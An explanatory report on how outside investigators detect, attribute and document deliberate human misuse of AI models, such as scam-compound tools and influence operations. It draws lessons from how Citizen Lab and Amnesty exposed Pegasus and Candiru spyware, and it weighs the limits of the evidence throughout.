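# Independent technical investigators and the detection of AI misuse

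## Who investigates AI misuse from outside, and where the evidence lies

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause harm, such as a gang running a fraud through a chatbot or a state agency filling social media with machine-written posts. It does not include harm that a model causes unprompted. Some writers define it more broadly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of the leading AI companies, includes any use of a system that departs from its intended purpose, malicious or not.

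The operator is the person, company or state agency that carries out the misuse. The provider is the company that runs the model and holds the records of its use. Providers publish accounts of misuse they have stopped, such as Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), but they choose what goes into them. An independent investigator is a person or group that examines misuse without working for the provider, the suspected operator or a prosecuting authority. These investigators work from artefacts, which are traces of misuse that someone can examine, such as a file, an account, a server, an image or a recording.

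University labs, nonprofits, journalists and security researchers have exposed mercenary spyware, the phone-hacking software that private companies sell mostly to governments, by examining victims' phones and the vendors' servers. This method may be harder to apply to AI misuse, because spyware has to run on the victim's phone, where it can leave traces, while an AI model usually runs on someone else's computer. The victim of an AI-assisted fraud may have only the messages the model produced, and it is not obvious how far an investigator can get with those towards identifying the model and the operator, and proving both.

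### Who the investigators are

The best-known university group is Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, which the political scientist Ron Deibert founded in 2001. Deibert had studied how commercial satellites could help verify arms-control agreements, and told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that the experience was formative. Citizen Lab still examines phones for spyware and also investigates influence operations, some of which use AI. Its *We Say You Want a Revolution* describes a network of fake accounts on X that spread AI-generated content to incite revolt in Iran.

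C4ADS, an American nonprofit, analyses data on conflict and security. It worked with the Associated Press reporter Erika Kinetz on its *Deceptive by Design* (2026), which drew on interviews with scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines and an analysis of the software they used. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, began by investigating the recommendation systems of large platforms. Its *AIF Annual Report 2023* describes generative AI on those platforms as a growing part of its work.

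Security companies also investigate AI misuse. Sophos' *AI in the underground* draws on posts in criminal forums, where the company's researchers have seen more offers since January 2026 to hire people who can use AI on others' behalf.

All of these groups depend on outside funding. According to Citizen Lab's *Who We Are*, the lab operates independently of government and corporate interests. Its funders are mostly private foundations, but they also include Canadian public bodies and a company, Psiphon, and firms such as Cisco have donated investigative tools. The claim of independence therefore refers to control of the research rather than to every source of funding. Grant terms affect that control. MacArthur Foundation's *University of Toronto, Munk School of Global Affairs* page lists $750,000 over three years from 2025 as flexible support, which leaves the choice of targets to the lab.

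Security companies have a more direct interest in what they find, because a firm that sells protection gains when a threat looks large. In September 2025, a report from MIT Sloan and the vendor Safe Security suggested that generative AI powered 80% of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. *The rise of AI in cyber threats*, itself published by the IT services company Advania, reports that cybersecurity researchers derided the figure. The figure can't be checked because, as Advania notes, the report never defined "powered by AI".

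Some teams are outside investigators only in certain cases. Google Threat Intelligence Group tracks how state-backed hackers use AI, and Google also sells AI models. The group can investigate misuse of a competitor's model from outside, but it speaks for the provider when the model is Google's own. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* gives AI companies some credit for publishing what they find, even where their motives are partly self-serving.

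Auditors are a different group. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes arrangements in which they work inside a company, on corporate devices or in closed rooms, under a duty of confidentiality. They can see records that outsiders cannot, but they cannot freely publish those records.

### Four tasks

An investigation has up to four tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others. Detection means establishing that someone is using an AI model to do harm. Model identification means finding out which model they used, and attribution means finding out which operator was responsible. Documentation means recording the harm, the artefacts and the analysis well enough for other people to check them.

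C4ADS found a roleplay chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 inside KT Smart Translation, a program that lets users message targets in over 100 languages, but it could not find any registered company that matched the one KT claimed to be. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) links a ChatGPT account to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had described a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. OpenAI's investigators found online posts that closely matched the description, but the posts did not appear to come from OpenAI's models, so the investigators had a likely operator but did not know which model, if any, had produced the posts.

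In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) hold that findings should withstand challenge in a court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute, which requires intact evidence, repeatable analysis and a record of who handled what. Repeating an analysis is harder with a chatbot than with a copied disk, which an investigator can examine again a year later. The provider may change or retire the model without notice, and the same model can answer the same question differently. Outside investigators can keep transcripts, times and the version name that the service reported, but they normally cannot prove which version produced the transcripts.

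### Three ways to reach a model

The simplest way to use an AI model is through a chat account. A person signs up with the provider, types a request into a web page or app, and copies the answer elsewhere. The provider sees the request and the answer, but not necessarily the email, advertisement or dating profile where the text ends up.

Software sends requests to a model through an interface called an API. A company's customer-service assistant, for example, can forward each customer's question to the model and display the reply, and the customer may never learn which model answered. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes the developer who trains a model, the deployer who builds a service on it and the user who types the queries. In the scam compounds that C4ADS studied, the software makers were the deployers and the scammers were the users. A provider that looked up its own customer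 in such a case would find the software maker first and might have no record of the scammer's name.

People can download open-weight models and run them on their own machines without an account, where the developer can't see how they are used. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and restricting AI models in use, and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. But the ratings apply to large commercial providers, and Ansari treats models on private hardware as a gap in coverage.

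That gap has limits. Some companies rent out access to open-weight models and, as the providers, may keep records. Other people run a model themselves but leave the machine open to the internet. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys studied such systems for 293 days, according to Dawan Africa's *Researchers flag 75percent of open source AI systems for potential criminal use* (2026). The Reuters reporter Vicens wrote in *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* that thousands of servers were outside the big platforms' controls and that safety restrictions had been removed in hundreds of cases.

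Operators also mix these forms. The user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports, one of which claimed that teams in the user's province had experimented with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm the claim, and knew of it only because the user also had a ChatGPT account.

### Three places where evidence lies

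Evidence of AI misuse lies in the provider's records, in the operator's tools and accounts, and in the outputs that reach the public or the victim. In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) catalogue what an AI system can leave behind, from prompts, logs and cached files to watermarks and bills. They tested the catalogue on the US government's investigation of a crash involving an Uber self-driving car, where investigators had the company's internal documents. The catalogue is a good guide to what evidence exists but little help in working out which of it an outsider can get.

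**The provider's records** are the richest of the three. They can contain the operator's requests as well as the answers, and they can show many requests together. Operators often ask for things that look harmless one at a time, which is why OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) stresses patterns of behaviour over single exchanges. But these records expire:

- For its API, OpenAI by default keeps logs that may include prompts and responses for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or the prevention of harm requires it. It treats account and billing information as a separate class of data.
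- Some approved API customers have an arrangement under which the company keeps no prompts or responses at all. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that would alert the company to the type and severity of suspected misuse without showing it the content.
- For consumer chats, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* promises to erase a conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it. The company may keep a chat that its automated systems flag for up to two years, and the safety scores for up to seven.
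- Since June 2026 Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even from business customers who otherwise have none. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the records of a customer who reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud stay with the cloud company.

If an outside investigator needs two months to connect a series of frauds, the provider may already have deleted the prompts the investigator asks about, unless it flagged them in time.

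**The operator's tools and accounts** include software, servers, websites, social media profiles and the devices people work on. Outsiders can get some of this material when operators advertise or distribute it. C4ADS downloaded some of the scammers' tools, read their source code, and collected websites, domain registrations and Telegram channels. A program that calls an AI service needs the service's address and a key, and Staeves and colleagues point out that such settings can link a system to those responsible for it. But operators can take their material down. In December 2025, during the C4ADS investigation, the makers of 007TG, one of the two sets of tools it covered, shut down their websites and channels. C4ADS had to rely on archived copies for much of the rest of its work.

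**Outputs** are the easiest to obtain, since the operator has to show them to somebody, but they are also the furthest from the operator. An image may carry a watermark or a record of its origin in its file data, but a sentence pasted into a messaging app normally carries neither. Staeves and colleagues judge that detecting deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio) still requires new techniques, while established techniques are enough to reconstruct what a user did from stored inputs and logs.

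The table sets out what an outsider can normally reach without the provider's help or a court order.

| How the operator reaches the model | Provider's records | Operator's tools and accounts | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat account | Out of reach | Public profiles, websites and advertisements, but not the chat history | Within reach once the operator posts or sends them |
| API inside other software | Out of reach; a cloud company may hold them | As for a chat account, plus the software itself if the operator distributes it | Within reach; the investigator can sometimes question the chatbot directly |
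| Open-weight model on the operator's own machine | None exist | Prompts and logs, if kept, sit on the operator's machine, out of reach unless it is exposed or someone leaks them | Within reach once the operator posts or sends them |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun similarly sort investigators by whether they have access to the model's internals, only the logs and settings of the service built on it, or only inputs and outputs. In their worked example, an AI financial assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider traces the cause with high confidence, the firm that deployed the assistant with medium confidence, and an outside regulator with low confidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun present the scheme as a starting point, and nobody has yet tested it across real investigations. Misuse also makes the outsider's position worse than the example suggests, because the deploying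 firm in the example wants to find the cause and shares its logs. When misuse is deliberate, the operator often holds those logs and has every reason to hide them.

### One fraud from three positions

Suppose a gang sets up a website for a fake letting agency. An assistant named Clara answers questions about flats in the site's chat window and asks each applicant for a deposit of 900 euros. Clara is a small program on a rented server that sends every question to a commercial model through an API and displays the reply. One member of the gang also uses an ordinary chat account to write the descriptions of the flats.

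The victim has the conversation with Clara, the website's address, the times of the messages and the name on the bank account that received the money. None of this shows whether Clara was a person or a program, let alone which model wrote the replies.

The provider has the API customer's account and billing details. Unless the customer has an exemption, it also keeps all the applicants' questions and the instructions that tell the model to act as Clara, but only for a few weeks. A genuine letting agency would send much the same requests, so they may not show that the flats are imaginary or that anyone paid. The provider also may not realise that the chat account belongs to the same gang.

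An outside investigator starts with the victim's screenshots and adds public information: the domain registration, the advertisements that led people to the site, other sites with the same photographs, and the stories of other victims. If the gang has left its program publicly downloadable, the code may show which model it uses. The provider holds the account holder's identity and the prompts, which the investigator can't see. If the gang had run an open-weight model on its own server, the victim and the investigator would have almost the same evidence, but there would be no provider to ask for the rest.

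OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer behind a romance scam that targeted men in Indonesia. The scam was very likely run from Cambodia and used a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. OpenAI's investigators could read the scammers' status reports, which listed each victim and the sum the gang hoped to extract. The scammers' messages suggested that they took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify the amount. The victims and their banks held the evidence of what had actually been paid.

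## How investigators exposed mercenary spyware

Mercenary spyware lets a customer access the messages, microphone and location of someone else's phone. Vendors build their systems to hide their customers' identities, but outside investigators with no access to the vendors' records have repeatedly shown which product infected a phone, and sometimes which government was probably responsible. In November 2021, the United States put two of the Israeli vendors they investigated, NSO Group and Candiru, on a trade blacklist (*United States Makes Efforts to Curb Misuse of Surveillance Technology*, 2022).

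An investigation usually starts when a target brings a suspicious message or phone to a lab. The lab looks for known traces of spyware, scans the internet for servers that behave like the spyware vendor's, and tries to link those servers to a customer. A second lab checks the result. The investigators then tell the phone maker, so it can fix the security flaw, and publish a report.

### The Mansoor case

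On 10 and 11 August 2016, Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights defender in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), received two text messages, each with a link, promising "new secrets" about torture in the country's prisons. Attackers had already sent him spyware from two other companies, in 2011 and 2012, and he forwarded the messages to Citizen Lab instead of clicking. Citizen Lab's *The Million Dollar Dissident* (2016) describes what followed.

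The researchers recognised the web address in the links. About a year earlier, they had been tracking Stealth Falcon, their name for a group that hacked critics of the UAE government. An email address in the records of one of the group's servers led them to three imitations of a website critical of Arab governments, and from there to an odd-looking site that they suspected was used for attacks. They scanned the internet for other servers that answered requests in the same distinctive way as that site's server, a pattern researchers call a fingerprint. They found 237, and the address in Mansoor's messages led to one of them.

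The researchers still had to work out whose servers these were. The machines were rented from cloud companies and most of the registration details were private, so the researchers turned to old scans of the internet. At least 19 of the 237 had once returned a different but equally distinctive response, and 83 addresses had returned it between October 2013 and September 2014. Domain names registered to NSO Group later pointed to two of the 83. This suggested a link to NSO but did not prove one, because internet addresses can change hands and the two had returned the response in March 2014, at least six months before NSO's domain names pointed to them.

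The researchers also found evidence in the software itself. They opened one of the links on their own factory-reset iPhone and watched it install an unknown program. Several hundred labels in the program's files contained the word "Pegasus", the name of NSO Group's spyware. Lookout, a mobile security company, examined the same material and agreed that the links exploited weaknesses in the iPhone that were not publicly known. Citizen Lab told Apple about the weaknesses and timed its report to come out with Apple's fix about ten days later.

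Citizen Lab was more cautious in identifying the operator than the spyware, and named the UAE government only as the likely operator. It pointed out that such attacks were expensive, that NSO sold only to governments and that the UAE had targeted Mansoor before. This evidence is circumstantial, and no technical evidence linked the attack to a particular government office. The lab also withheld its full list of domain names because some customers might have been using them for legitimate police work.

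### Amnesty's forensic method

Mansoor had a message he could forward to investigators, but many later attacks were "zero-click", meaning they needed no action from the victim and might leave nothing visible on the screen. Investigators therefore had to find evidence inside the phone. NSO Group claimed that Pegasus "leaves no traces whatsoever", which Amnesty International set out to disprove in its *Forensic Methodology Report* in July 2021. Amnesty's Security Lab had examined phones for the Pegasus Project, in which more than 80 journalists from 17 media organisations investigated the use of the spyware.

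Many of the traces were names of programs, which an iPhone logs when they run and use its network connection. Amnesty looked for unfamiliar names that first appeared at about the time the phone contacted a known Pegasus server, or when another known Pegasus program appeared. It could then use the list of names it built this way to help identify infections on other phones. One harmless program added to the list by mistake could produce false findings later, so it mattered that somebody else checked the work.

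Amnesty and Forbidden Stories, the nonprofit that coordinated the Pegasus Project, asked Citizen Lab to review Amnesty's method. They supplied backups of several devices and a description of the method, but no information about whose devices they were. Citizen Lab's *Independent Peer Review of Amnesty International’s Forensic Methods for Identifying Pegasus Spyware* (2021) confirmed that Amnesty had correctly identified infections in four backups and judged the method sound. Citizen Lab had compiled a list of suspicious program names from its own cases, and it included 28 of the 45 names Amnesty had identified. The lab had never seen any of the 45 in a harmless app.

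Four backups are too few to show how often the method misses an infection or reports one that isn't there. The two groups had also exchanged lists of Pegasus domain names in July 2020, so they knew something of each other's work. But by Citizen Lab's account, each had already developed much the same way of finding the servers, which is better evidence for the method than the four phones alone. According to the news site Rappler, Amnesty also released its checking software, the Mobile Verification Toolkit, so other people could look for the same traces.

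A program name shows that Pegasus was on a phone, but not which of NSO's customers put it there. To work that out, Amnesty compared the accounts and web addresses that attackers had used against different people. If attackers had used the same account against two phones, Amnesty concluded that the same customer had chosen both. This assumed that customers did not share accounts, which outsiders could not confirm until a lawsuit by WhatsApp and its owner Meta made NSO's internal documents public.

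Testimony cited in Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* (2026) supports the assumption that each NSO customer had its own attack infrastructure. According to the testimony, an NSO department called White Services anonymously registered new accounts, domains and servers for each customer so that exposing one would not expose the rest. This separation also allowed investigators to tell the customers apart. Across hundreds of cases, Amnesty had never found two customers using the same attack account or domain. Investigators still have to infer each customer's name from who the victims are and where they live.

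### Spyware delivered by advertisements

On 15 October 2026, Citizen Lab and Confiant, a company that protects online advertising from criminals, published parallel investigations of Discover-Tech, an Israeli firm that presented itself as an ordinary buyer of advertising space. Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection* (2026) reported that the firm helped spyware vendors track and hack people through advertisements. The report was the first public confirmation that anyone had delivered zero-click mercenary spyware this way. An advertisement only had to appear on the screen, so a victim would have had nothing suspicious to report.

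The broadcaster Al Jazeera gave Citizen Lab its network traffic logs and agreed to be named. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops ad vendor it listed since 2020 after 45-device spyware attack*, separates what the researchers documented from what they inferred. The logs showed devices contacting Discover-Tech's domains, then a server that Candiru used to check potential targets, and then a server that controlled Candiru's spyware. This sequence occurred repeatedly, so coincidence is unlikely. The researchers also recovered a file from a compromised device, and the server addresses in it matched their fingerprint for Candiru. They compared the spyware with a Candiru attack they had captured in 2021, according to EconoTimes' *Citizen Lab Links Discover-Tech Ads to Candiru Spyware Attacks* (2026).

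Much of the remaining evidence came from files that Discover-Tech had carelessly left exposed to the public. They included the source code of its Controlium platform, login records, and nearly four billion records of its bids for advertising space. The code showed that customers could select individual people as targets. The bidding records covered March to June 2026 and showed the company's advertisements on nearly 200,000 websites and apps. These records are good evidence of the system's reach, but they do not cover the attacks on Al Jazeera, which took place in 2024 and 2025.

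According to Smalley (2026), in *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say*, Confiant analysed ad-targeting data and found signs that the advertisements had appeared on networks of the US Department of Defense, the International Criminal Court, the International Atomic Energy Agency and Estonia's Information System Authority. Citizen Lab had also found such signs on sensitive networks, including NATO's. Both groups therefore had evidence of where the advertisements had gone, and logs from Al Jazeera also let Citizen Lab show what had happened to devices at one organisation. In a later Confiant report, *MoldyRoost*, Roshan and Stein (2026) summarise the company's October finding as an assessment that people were building advertising infrastructure to pick targets for spyware, which is a narrower claim than saying that devices were infected.

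News reports disagreed about how many people had been hacked. Smalley wrote that at least 45 journalists used infected devices. Heer (2026), in *How Targeted Ads Become a Pipeline for Zero-Click Mercenary Spyware*, quotes CBC News as reporting that at least 45 devices were infected. The headline of Committee to Protect Journalists' *Israeli ad-tech firm enables spyware targeting* (2026) describes devices as targeted rather than infected, and EconoTimes says that 45 is not a count of confirmed infections. The safest reading is that the attackers targeted at least 45 Al Jazeera devices and infected some of them. This is consistent with Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* (2026), which expresses high confidence that devices at the network were both targeted and infected. The number of journalists may be lower than the number of devices, since one person may use a phone and a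 laptop.

Other things remained unknown. An advertisement on a government network does not mean that anyone hacked a device there, and Smalley notes that the report did not say how many officials' devices were compromised. Rijo lists as inferences Citizen Lab's views that particular Controlium accounts belonged to Candiru and two other companies, and that Discover-Tech's main purpose was to serve spyware vendors. Discover-Tech and Candiru did not answer the lab's questions by its deadline. Attributing the spyware to Candiru also does not identify the customer who wanted to spy on Al Jazeera.

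Before the report came out, Google ended Discover-Tech's access to its advertising exchanges, and the trade body IAB Europe removed the firm from its list of vendors on 8 October. Discover-Tech had been an approved vendor for almost six years.

### Why the method worked, and where it failed

The method depended first on traces left on the victim's own device. Mansoor did not need permission from NSO Group, Apple or a court to let researchers see his messages, and a second lab can check a phone or its backup. But vendors have learned to remove the traces. Citizen Lab found that Pegasus began deleting entries from one of the iPhone's logs in late 2019 or early 2020. The deletion was incomplete and left an anomaly that the lab had never seen without Pegasus, which for a time helped the lab detect the spyware.

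Investigators can't count on such mistakes. Predator, a rival product, leaves little evidence on a phone, according to Recorded Future's *Intellexa’s Global Corporate Web*. Phone makers can also destroy evidence without meaning to. Risky Bulletin's *iOS 26 change deletes clues of old spyware infections* reports that an iPhone software update did this. Even an intact log may be incomplete. Citizen Lab noted, in findings quoted by the Indian news site The Wire, that one important log gains entries only while the phone is using mobile data. So a phone without traces may still have been infected.

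Spyware vendors reused infrastructure because they could not afford to build a new system for every target. Once Citizen Lab had the fingerprint of one server, it could therefore find hundreds, and it had the list ready before Mansoor's messages arrived. Publishing such findings makes it harder to find servers the next time. NSO Group appears to have launched a new server design on 2 September 2018, about a month after Amnesty and Citizen Lab both published reports on the company. The two groups had to start again, but they found the new servers as well.

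It also helped that there were **few vendors**. Attacks on iPhones were rare and expensive. In November 2015 the company Zerodium paid one million dollars for a set of weaknesses similar to those used against Mansoor. A lab that learned to recognise a handful of products could use the knowledge for years, as Citizen Lab did with the Candiru attack it had captured in 2021. Researchers could also check much of the earlier research against a single leak. Amnesty International obtained internal files from Intellexa, the company associated with Predator, and its *To Catch a Predator* (2025) found that they confirmed work by Citizen Lab, Recorded Future and Google.

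**Phone makers that warn targets** helped investigators reach people who had noticed nothing. Apple sends a threat notification to users whom it believes spyware operators have targeted. Citizen Lab's *Counterintelligence for civil society* treats these notifications as high-confidence indicators of targeting. Apple sent one to Rade Bajić, who had investigated official corruption in Serbia as a prosecutor. A notification gives the lab a reason to examine a phone, but the lab must still find out what happened to it. In October 2026 it was still investigating Bajić's case.

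Even with warnings, the method relies on volunteers. In *Disarming a Cyber Mercenary, Patching Apple Zero Days*, Ron Deibert, the director of Citizen Lab, acknowledged the debt to Mansoor, calling his misfortunes "the gift that won't stop giving" for researchers. People who know and trust a lab are more likely to send it their phones, so the published cases probably over-represent activists and journalists. Volunteers may also come forward too late. In August 2015, the Mexican journalist Rafael Cabrera posted pictures on Twitter of suspicious messages containing links that matched servers Citizen Lab had connected to NSO Group. The links no longer worked when researchers tried them months later, so the lab could not capture the spyware.

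Vendors have also contested the findings. The Pegasus Project began with a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers that the journalists believed NSO Group's customers had selected as possible targets. NSO denied that the list had anything to do with its technology. In 2021 the investigators could respond that they had found Pegasus on listed phones, but they could not check the list against NSO's records.

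Court documents from the WhatsApp lawsuit later provided pictures of NSO's sales staff demonstrating Pegasus on test numbers, some of which were also on the leaked list. An NSO sales representative used one of them, an American number, and reported a failed attempt to infect it on 9 May 2019. The list shows that the number was selected that day. A Peruvian test number also appeared in both sources in the same month. Amnesty concluded that two groups of numbers on the list came from systems that NSO used for demonstrations. This is strong evidence that the list is genuine, although it came five years after the original reports. A number's presence on the list still shows only that someone selected it, not that they infected the phone.

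### Which conditions hold for AI misuse

Someone who receives a fraudulent message written by a chatbot can give it to investigators, as Mansoor did. But its wording may be weak evidence, since a model could write the same sentence for an honest business, whereas investigators had never seen the Pegasus program names in harmless use. Investigators can get better evidence when operators distribute software with a model inside it. C4ADS could download and examine the scammers' translation programs. An investigator can also question a fraudulent chatbot while it is online, though it may disappear as quickly as the links in Cabrera's messages did.

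Servers are weaker evidence of AI misuse than they were of spyware. A phone has no innocent reason to contact a Pegasus server, but an AI provider's API serves honest and dishonest customers from the same machines. A program's contact with the API may identify the provider, but it does not show misuse. However, people who misuse models also reuse their own websites, accounts and software, and investigators can look for patterns in those, much as Citizen Lab did with NSO's servers. Such a search could link several frauds to one gang even if it does not show which model the gang used.

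Only a few companies run the leading commercial models, so investigators trying to identify the model used may have a short list to consider. Open-weight models lengthen that list, partly because many people can modify them. The bigger difference between spyware and AI misuse is how much identifying the tool narrows down who used it. NSO Group sold only to governments, so finding Pegasus on a phone immediately pointed towards a state, whereas finding that a fraudster used ChatGPT rules out hardly anyone.

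Warnings to victims may be the hardest condition to reproduce. Apple was not selling the spyware, had its own reasons to expose it, and could contact the owners of the phones under attack. An AI provider's customer is the operator misusing its tool, not the victim. The provider can close the account, but it often will not know who received the text. OpenAI did see a list of victims in the Indonesian romance scam, because the scammers had put their status reports into ChatGPT. Messaging apps and social networks are closer to Apple's position because they know who sent and received a message, but they may be unable to tell that a model wrote it.

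## Examining the software that misusers build on AI models

A program that calls a commercial AI model normally needs the address of an API, the name of a model and an access key, a string of characters that identifies the account to charge. Many programs also send stored instructions in ordinary language, such as telling the model to play a certain character. If the developer puts this information in the program that users download, anyone with a copy can look for it, much as Citizen Lab found the word "Pegasus" in the files that infected its test iPhone.

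Developers can hide traces of a program's AI use by encrypting the code, or by making the program contact their own server, which then calls the model. In the second case, an investigator who takes the program apart may find only the server's address. So a program without visible traces may still use AI, and an investigator can answer only some questions from the traces that are visible.

| Trace in the program | What it can show | What it leaves open |
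|---|---|---|
| Address of an API | The service that the program can contact | Whether the program ever contacted it, and which model it used if the service offers several |
| Name of a model | The model the developer planned for, and roughly how old the code is | Whether users chose that model, and how often |
| Access key | The account that pays, if the provider looks it up | The account holder's name, and whether someone stole the key |
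| Stored instructions | What the developer wanted the model to do, and sometimes the developer's language | What the model replied, and whether a victim ever saw it |
| Author and copyright details | Sometimes the developer | Whether the details are false or came from a development tool |

### AI tools in scam compounds

Scam compounds are sites, many of them in Southeast Asia, where criminal gangs make workers defraud people online. Many of the workers are victims of trafficking. *Before the First Click* (Kolobrodova, 2026) explains that C4ADS and the Associated Press (AP) wanted to know which AI tools these workers used, how the tools incorporated AI models and who was behind them. C4ADS published its report in February 2026. In June, AP and FRONTLINE, a documentary series on the American broadcaster PBS, published a wider investigation of the American technology that scammers use. AP gave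 29 September as the premiere date of the accompanying documentary, *Scammed*.

C4ADS began its investigation by interviewing scammers, and from those interviews it identified two sets of tools, the 007TG suite and KT Smart Translation. The interviews matter because a translation program's code doesn't show whether its users are criminals. Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* acknowledges that the software also has legitimate uses, and the makers advertised it to Chinese businesses that wanted customers abroad.

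The 007TG suite's 13 products could, among other things, run many social media accounts at once, send bulk messages and supply temporary phone numbers. C4ADS argued that such features, together with heavy advertising on Telegram, suggested that the developers might be trying to attract scammers. This is plausible, but an aggressive marketing firm might want most of the same features, so the scammers' testimony is better evidence of misuse.

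C4ADS focused on two of the 13 products because it could get more data on them. SCRM Champion let a user handle conversations on 15 platforms from one screen and send automatic replies. CloudSeven let an employer watch workers' computers remotely and take random screenshots.

### What the code showed

C4ADS downloaded CloudSeven and KT Smart Translation, both built with Electron, a framework for turning web-page code into a desktop program. Electron packs the front-end code, which runs on the user's computer, into a single archive file. C4ADS unpacked these files and searched them for AI models, but it could not reach any code on the software makers' servers.

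CloudSeven's code contained the names of more than 20 AI models and providers. C4ADS listed 20 of them, including OpenAI, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. The code could send a request to any of these services in the right format and convert the answer into a form CloudSeven could use. Users could choose a version, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic released that model in February 2025, so the developers probably worked on the code after that.

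The figure combines model families such as Claude and Llama, companies such as OpenAI and Mistral, and services such as Azure and Fireworks that host models, including other companies' models. It is therefore not a count of separate models. The list may also be long because programmers can add a ready-made library that supports dozens of AI services, and every name in the library then appears in their program, whether or not customers use that service. C4ADS does not discuss this possibility.

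It is also unclear what CloudSeven used the models for. 007TG advertised AI-generated reports on employees' behaviour, and C4ADS's summary says the 20 or more models were used to produce them. But a separate file handled the monitoring, and C4ADS could not determine which models, if any, that file used. The code shows that CloudSeven could call many models, but the claim that they helped overseers monitor trafficked workers rests mainly on 007TG's own description of its product.

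KT Smart Translation offered translation through Google Translate, DeepL, ChatGPT and the South Korean service Papago. It also had four chatbots that a scammer could open during a conversation with a target: a Gemini chatbot, one that only handled bug reports, one that searched the web, and the roleplay bot. Users could give the roleplay bot knowledge about a profession so that they could pose as someone who worked in it. Its stored instructions were in Chinese, and all four bots appeared to reply in Chinese by default. C4ADS inferred that the developers spoke Chinese and expected most of their customers to speak it too, which seems reasonable.

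C4ADS identified GPT-4 as the model behind the search and roleplay bots by installing a trial version of KT and asking the bots. Their answers are weak evidence because a model can't inspect its own files. It answers from its training or its instructions, and both can be wrong. In December 2024, the news site TechCrunch found that DeepSeek's V3 model often identified itself as ChatGPT.

KT's developers had also kept the roleplay bot from discussing who had made it. They could just as easily have told it which model to name, and a seller may want to advertise a famous model while paying for a cheaper one. Even an OpenAI model might answer "GPT-4" when it is actually a later related model, such as GPT-4o. Researchers have developed tests that identify a model from its answers, but C4ADS did not report using one.

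Encryption prevented C4ADS from reading SCRM Champion's code, but the product's help pages listed APIs from OpenAI and from Dify, a platform for building applications on language models. These listings connected SCRM Champion with OpenAI but not with a particular OpenAI model. Dify added to the uncertainty because developers can use it to switch between models or combine several in one task.

C4ADS also found a 2024 advertisement for a freelance engineer to build SCRM Champion. The anonymous poster, apparently connected with 007TG, wanted the program to translate text and audio automatically through services such as ChatGPT and DeepL, and to let users check whether anyone else in their network had already contacted a target. The advertisement is good evidence of what the makers wanted, but not of what the engineer eventually built.

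### Who made the tools

The code did not identify KT's developers. KT's program listed Electron Vite, a free programming tool, as its developer, and that tool's lead developer as its copyright holder. C4ADS recognised these as default entries that KT's developers had not replaced, perhaps on purpose. A careless investigator might have accused Electron Vite's lead developer, whose only known connection with KT was that they wrote a tool anyone can use.

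C4ADS learned more about 007TG from records outside the software. Domain registrations linked websites for 007TG's tools to HiSeven, a marketing company registered in Singapore. In July 2025, a page on HiSeven's domain advertised the 007TG suite and linked to its bots on Telegram and WhatsApp. By October, the page required a login and described its owner as a property developer. Singapore's company register showed that HiSeven had the same chief executive as BitSky, the platform where customers bought 007TG's products.

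C4ADS concluded from this that 007TG and HiSeven were likely the same business. The evidence is circumstantial, but it comes from several sources and supports the same conclusion. It concerns the software's makers, not the gangs that bought the software.

HiSeven signed an agreement with Alibaba Cloud in 2024, and Alibaba Cloud's online marketplace listed both SCRM Champion and CloudSeven. A large cloud company therefore helped distribute the tools, but the listings do not show that it knew scammers were using them.

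C4ADS also found a possible connection to another criminal case. After 007TG closed, web pages advertising its products sent visitors to Haiwang SCRM, a similar tool whose website the Chinese authorities had seized in late 2025. Logs that the authorities published showed that the people behind Haiwang had communicated with 007TG's chatbots and had access to SCRM Champion's administration page. They had probably also tried to knock SCRM Champion offline, so they may have been rivals rather than partners.

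### How the companies responded

AP shared information with the companies it planned to name. Associated Press' *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026) reports that OpenAI used this information to identify and ban three accounts that had been using its models to support online scams. Kolobrodova says OpenAI cut off one scam tool's access to its models. These descriptions can both be true, since the makers of one tool may have held several accounts. Neither source names the tool, but KT seems the likelier candidate because 007TG had announced its closure six months before AP's story. However, OpenAI may have acted before that announcement.

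The ban is better evidence of misuse than anything in the code. C4ADS could show only that the tools could call OpenAI's models. OpenAI could check AP's information against its own records, and it concluded that the accounts had supported scams. But in its statement to AP, OpenAI did not say how heavily the scammers had used the models or how many victims were involved. A ban may have little effect on a tool like CloudSeven, whose users could switch to another provider's model.

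Google, like OpenAI, told AP that it had robust programmes to stop scammers from abusing its tools.

The other responses came mostly from companies that carry internet traffic. AP had analysed 202,013 connections made by devices at four compounds in Myanmar between February 2025 and January 2026. The records came from commercially available advertising data and gave each device's location and internet address, which let AP identify the company that had carried each connection. A US-registered company had carried about one in five.

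Oracle said it was working with law enforcement on AP's material. UpCloud, a Finnish cloud company with servers in the United States, said AP's enquiry had led it to review and refine how it assesses risk. Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet company, did not respond to detailed requests for comment. The internet service providers said they could not see the content their networks carried. None would disclose information about specific customers, although several said they had acted on AP's reporting.

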